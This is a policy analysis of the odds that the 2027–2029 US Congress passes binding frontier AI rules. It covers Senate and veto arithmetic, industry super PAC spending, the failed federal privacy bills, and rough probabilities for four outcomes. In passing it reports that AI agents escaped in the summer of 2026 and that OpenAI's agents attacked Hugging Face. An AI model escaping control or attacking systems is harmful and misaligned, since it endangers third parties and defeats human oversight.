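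Meeting with legislators does not necessarily win their votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In three out of four cases, the money had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Access may still be worth buying for a group that mostly wants to stop or soften bills, because much of that work happens before any recorded vote. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that a few members who can block regulation may be as useful as many who can pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

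### What the exit poll can show

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Advocates of regulation quickly cited the result as a mandate.

The 56% figure combines two issues. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on local electricity bills may have no opinion about safety audits for frontier models. The figure also doesn't show which way the issue pushed voters, though answers to the second question suggest it was mostly against the industry. People tend to call many things a major factor when a pollster asks about each in turn. AI ranked well down the list in the Blue Rose Research poll earlier in the year, although concern has grown since.

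Democrats had several other advantages. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. Democratic candidates also outspent Republicans in several of the closest Senate races.

The local ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion because the questions carried no party labels. According to Stan, voters decided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. That is strong evidence of opposition to data centres, but no state or city asked its voters whether a company should have to submit a frontier model to an outside auditor before releasing it.

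## The odds of binding federal rules for frontier AI

The Democrats who take over Congress on 3 January 2027 can pass almost any AI bill they agree on through the House, but they need Republican votes to get it through the Senate or override a veto. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The two undecided races were runoffs in Louisiana, and the party had won 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*).

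### Where a bill can die

| Stage | What a bill needs | What Democrats have |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | A majority on each committee that handles it | A majority on all of them |
| House floor | 218 votes | 260, so 42 can defect |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 votes | 56, so 4 Republicans must join |
| Final Senate vote | 51 votes | 56 |
| President | A signature | A president who opposes mandatory rules |
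| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 votes | 260, so 30 Republicans must join |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 votes | 56, so 11 Republicans must join |

The Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting, so the last two rows assume that every member votes. If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would be 28 House votes short instead of 30.

A frontier bill could stall for months in House committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a single AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it in November to protect their jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues noted. Without such a panel, several committees may share a bill, and each chair can delay or rewrite it. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 and now wants to chair the Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations", and in October she and other senior Democrats asked the largest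 developers to report cases where their systems had acted in unintended ways, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story.

The House floor should be the easiest stage. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small factions have a lot of influence when a majority is narrow. This majority is wide enough that a few dozen Democrats close to the industry could not stop a bill alone.

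In the Senate, four Republican votes look attainable. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that 60 votes are "probably possible" because AI divides the parties less than most subjects do. He names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pushed for action, but they have backed different bills. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want to let people sue when AI agents hack them. Kennedy wanted to require developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down, and the Senate blocked his bill in September. A bill needs four Republicans to support the same text, and they may ask for limits on state laws, which could lose Democratic votes.

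Leading the Future's spokesman was right that AI regulation cannot pass "without 60 votes in the Senate", at least while the filibuster lasts, but 60 votes would not be enough to override a presidential veto.

### What Trump might sign

In an interview broadcast two days before the election, Trump said he might have to become "Mr Veto" if Democrats won the midterms, and predicted that after a month or two of vetoes they would "come over and make a deal", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he may be ‘Mr Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*. This was his best-known remark about a Democratic Congress, but it was not about AI.

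Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. In September he told technology executives that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and that he wanted to keep the American lead, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. He has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story, and the accord he signed with six companies in September is voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue that Trump might still be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day".

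Overriding a Trump veto would be hard. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Threat Sends Chilling Message* counts ten vetoes in his first term and two in December 2025, and Congress overrode only one of the twelve. The two recent vetoes concerned a water pipeline in Colorado and land that a Florida tribe uses. Both bills had passed easily, yet the House failed to override either veto. Republicans may be bolder after a heavy defeat, but an AI bill matters far more to Trump than the pipeline did.

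The only Trump veto that Congress overrode was of the annual defence bill, which he rejected at the end of 2020 partly because it did not repeal the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. That supports the idea of putting an AI rule into a bill that Congress has to pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign a defence bill with almost anything in it, because Trump wants money for the military and the Iran war (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

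West was talking about restrictions on chip exports, which leaders of both parties want in this December's defence bill. Those restrictions put duties on chip sellers, not frontier developers, so they would not be a binding frontier rule. The harder step for a frontier rule would be getting into the bill, since negotiators tend to leave out whatever threatens the rest, as they did with preemption in 2025. A duty to report serious incidents, which takes a page or two, might survive, but a licensing system for verifiers probably would not. The first defence bill that the new Congress writes from the start is due at the end of 2027.

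Trump also wants a federal override of state AI laws, which only Congress can give him. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted that this would satisfy their voters. The framework imposes no safety duty on frontier developers, so Democrats would have to add one and offer some preemption in return.

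### Why blocking is cheaper than passing

If a bill must get through six stages and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is about 26%. An opponent who cuts the chance at any one stage to 40% halves that to 13%, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to 33%. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that does well in the House will usually do better in the Senate too, but an opponent can still target the stage where the bill is weakest.

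Opponents also need fewer votes than supporters. Forty-one senators can keep a filibuster going, and 34 senators or 146 House members can sustain a veto. Republicans have 44 senators and at least 173 House members. Any friendly member can also help delay or soften a bill, as NDTV Profit notes. Leading the Future had about $20 million left after the election, enough to lobby and to threaten a few primary challenges in 2028.

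For now, though, Trump's veto is the main obstacle, and the network did not have to pay for it. If he dropped his opposition, the main obstacle would become the 60 votes needed in the Senate, and a few wavering Republican senators would matter a great deal to both sides. The industry's money may matter more when it supports Trump directly, like the $25 million the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. Such gifts probably did not create his position, because he revoked Biden's AI order within days of returning to office.

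Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, which also works against the industry. Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a law preempting state rules, because otherwise the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in place. Unions, state legislators and safety groups can now block a preemption bill as easily as the network can block an audit requirement, and committee chairs are friendlier to them.

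### Did the money backfire?

The case that it did is strongest on rival funding, because Leading the Future's threats led to the creation of Public First, which by its own figures later outspent Leading the Future.

That money also supported members who may now write the rules. On 19 November, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First had helped in her primary, published an outline for an AI safety bill with two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy had already introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so she was probably an ally before Public First backed her. Still, supporters would need 30 Republicans like her to override a veto.

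The best evidence that industry support became a liability is that Brockman and Conway stopped donating, even though they had every reason to defend their investment. Darline Graham's defeat is weaker evidence.

It is much less likely that the super PACs made AI an important issue. Their advertisements rarely mentioned AI, while data centres and the summer's escapes of AI agents were in the news for months. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and the result would probably have been much the same without Leading the Future.

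The best evidence that industry spending deters legislators is still the weakening of the RAISE Act in Albany, and that case is ambiguous. There is little sign of deterrence in Congress. More than two dozen House members of both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, and the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These counts leave out members who kept quiet out of fear, but they would be lower if the threat of industry spending had scared most of Congress.

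The backfire probably made Congress more likely to vote on a frontier AI bill. It did much less to improve the chances that a bill becomes law, because neither network has changed Trump's mind.

### What happened to the privacy bills

Congress has tried to strike a similar bargain over personal data. After California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, many companies asked for a single federal law to replace the growing number of state ones. In 2019 the leading members of the Senate Commerce Committee published rival proposals. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would have left stricter state laws standing and let individuals sue, while Roger Wicker, a Republican, would have overridden those state laws and given individuals no right to sue.

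The compromise came in 2022 as the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois' law on fingerprints and face scans, and let individuals sue after a delay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. Both opponents were California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, who two years later urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. The committee had rejected Eshoo's proposal to let states go further than the federal law. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and the House never voted on it. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, thought its enforcement too weak.

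In 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new text with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. It would also have overridden most state laws. To win over Republicans, the House drafters removed protections against discrimination, and civil rights groups turned against the bill. House Republican leaders still objected, and in June the committee cancelled its vote shortly before the session. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

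The federal privacy bills failed even though President Biden had asked for a privacy law and there was no threat of a veto. One passed committee 53–2 but still failed because a few well-placed people disliked its terms. Meanwhile, about twenty states passed their own privacy laws, and companies adapted to them.

A frontier bill will face some of the same problems. In 2022 the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, came from California, the state with the most to lose. In 2027 Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who will lead the two chambers, both come from New York, which has its own frontier law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, will hold Pelosi's old seat. None of the three has promised to oppose every federal cap on state rules, but they have reason to scrutinize any bill that overrides their states' laws.

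In some ways, a frontier AI law would be easier to pass than a federal privacy law. Frontier rules affect perhaps a dozen companies, while privacy rules affect almost every business that keeps customer records. The privacy bills also stalled over private lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on federal and state officials for enforcement. However, Lori Trahan plans separate legislation on liability for harm caused by AI systems, and if Democrats combined it with the FRONTIER Act, the fight over lawsuits would probably return.

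Like the push for federal AI rules, the push for a federal privacy law had support from some large companies and was backed by public alarm. Apple and Microsoft asked for a privacy law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy used data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts, led to hearings but no federal privacy statute.

### What people close to the subject expect

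Keith reported on a Broadband Breakfast event on 1 December where three people on different sides of the preemption debate discussed the prospects for a comprehensive federal AI law. Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one either. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association expected some movement but doubted that a law would be comprehensive.

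Others are more hopeful, usually over a longer period. Nat Purser works for a research institute that wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because state laws were putting pressure on it. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition and Democrats could use must-pass bills.

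None of them estimated the odds of a frontier law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the odds that at least a couple of the chip restrictions would pass as high as 65%, but his group campaigns for such laws, and both parties' House leaders support the restrictions.

### Four outcomes

The table gives rough chances for the period up to January 2029, when the new Congress ends. They are judgements based on the vote counts and the privacy bills, and any of them could easily be wrong by half.

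| Outcome | Chance | How industry money pushes | Strictness for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law with a ceiling | 12% | Towards it, and towards lighter duties | Anything from published plans to licensed verifiers |
| Federal law with a floor, or one that leaves state laws alone | 9% | Against it | At least as strict as the state laws |
| Deadlock, with state laws in force | 67% | Towards it in Congress, and against new state laws | Published plans now, audits from 2028, perhaps much more |
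| Emergency action after an incident | 12% | Little effect once the incident has happened | Strong powers over dangerous models, few routine duties |

Congress might have a 20% chance of passing a federal ceiling on state AI rules. If it did, there is perhaps a 60% chance that Trump would sign it, because it would give him the single standard he has asked for. The chance of passage is low because of opposition from unions, the 203 state lawmakers who opposed the June draft, and Trahan's own move towards a floor. A ceiling need not be weak. LawAI, the institute where Charlie Bullock works, wrote that Congress should not pass the June draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July. Leading the Future's money would matter most in the negotiations over the bill's duties,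 where the group could try to keep the limit on the states and remove the verifiers.

A federal floor is the version Democrats are more likely to pass, with perhaps a 30% chance, mostly by attaching a short duty to a larger bill. It gives Trump nothing he wants, so its chance of getting past him is also around 30%. Butler argued at the December event that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies a common standard in practice. Schruers said there that the aim was not preemption "for its own sake" and that what mattered was whether the country had a harmonised approach. If he meant it, a high enough floor might satisfy some of the industry. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The two sides are closer on frontier safety than on AI in general, but companies'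 lobbyists would still fight a floor that left California free to go further.

If Congress deadlocks, the three state frontier laws would stay in place. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States* that Connecticut also has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Democrats won six more governorships in November and took full control of six more states, so more state laws like these are likely.

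California's rules could become stricter than anything Congress is likely to pass. The experts Newsom convened want the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News. That would undo the industry's main success since SB 1047, which was letting each company write its own safety plan. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision falls to the legislature and his successor. AI companies would spend heavily against such a law in Sacramento. If they lost, they would have a much stronger reason to accept federal duties in return for a limit on state rules, as car makers did in the 1960s. The deadlock in Congress could therefore end in a federal law after 2028. It could also end in court, if the Justice Department challenged a state frontier AI law and won.

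**Emergency action.** This estimate assumes a 30% chance of an incident much worse than those of 2026, and a 40% chance that Washington would respond to it with a binding measure. The 2026 incidents are a reason for caution, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and by early December Congress had produced several bills but no statute. One of the bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Crowell & Moring and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Such a law would be strict with a model that had already done damage, but it would not require audits of other models.

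Trump could also respond with an order under existing powers, which might stop one model but would not create a lasting duty. If about half of the emergency cases produced a statute, the chance of a binding frontier rule by January 2029 would be around 27%.

After a disaster, legislators often use whatever text is ready. In June 2002, despite opposition from the accounting industry and House Republicans who wanted a weaker bill, the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill to regulate company auditors more tightly. A week later the telecoms company WorldCom admitted an accounting fraud of nearly $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 in July, and President Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, later that month. Industry spending that softens a frontier AI bill in 2027 could therefore matter even if the bill does not pass that year, because Congress might pass the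 softened text after a disaster.
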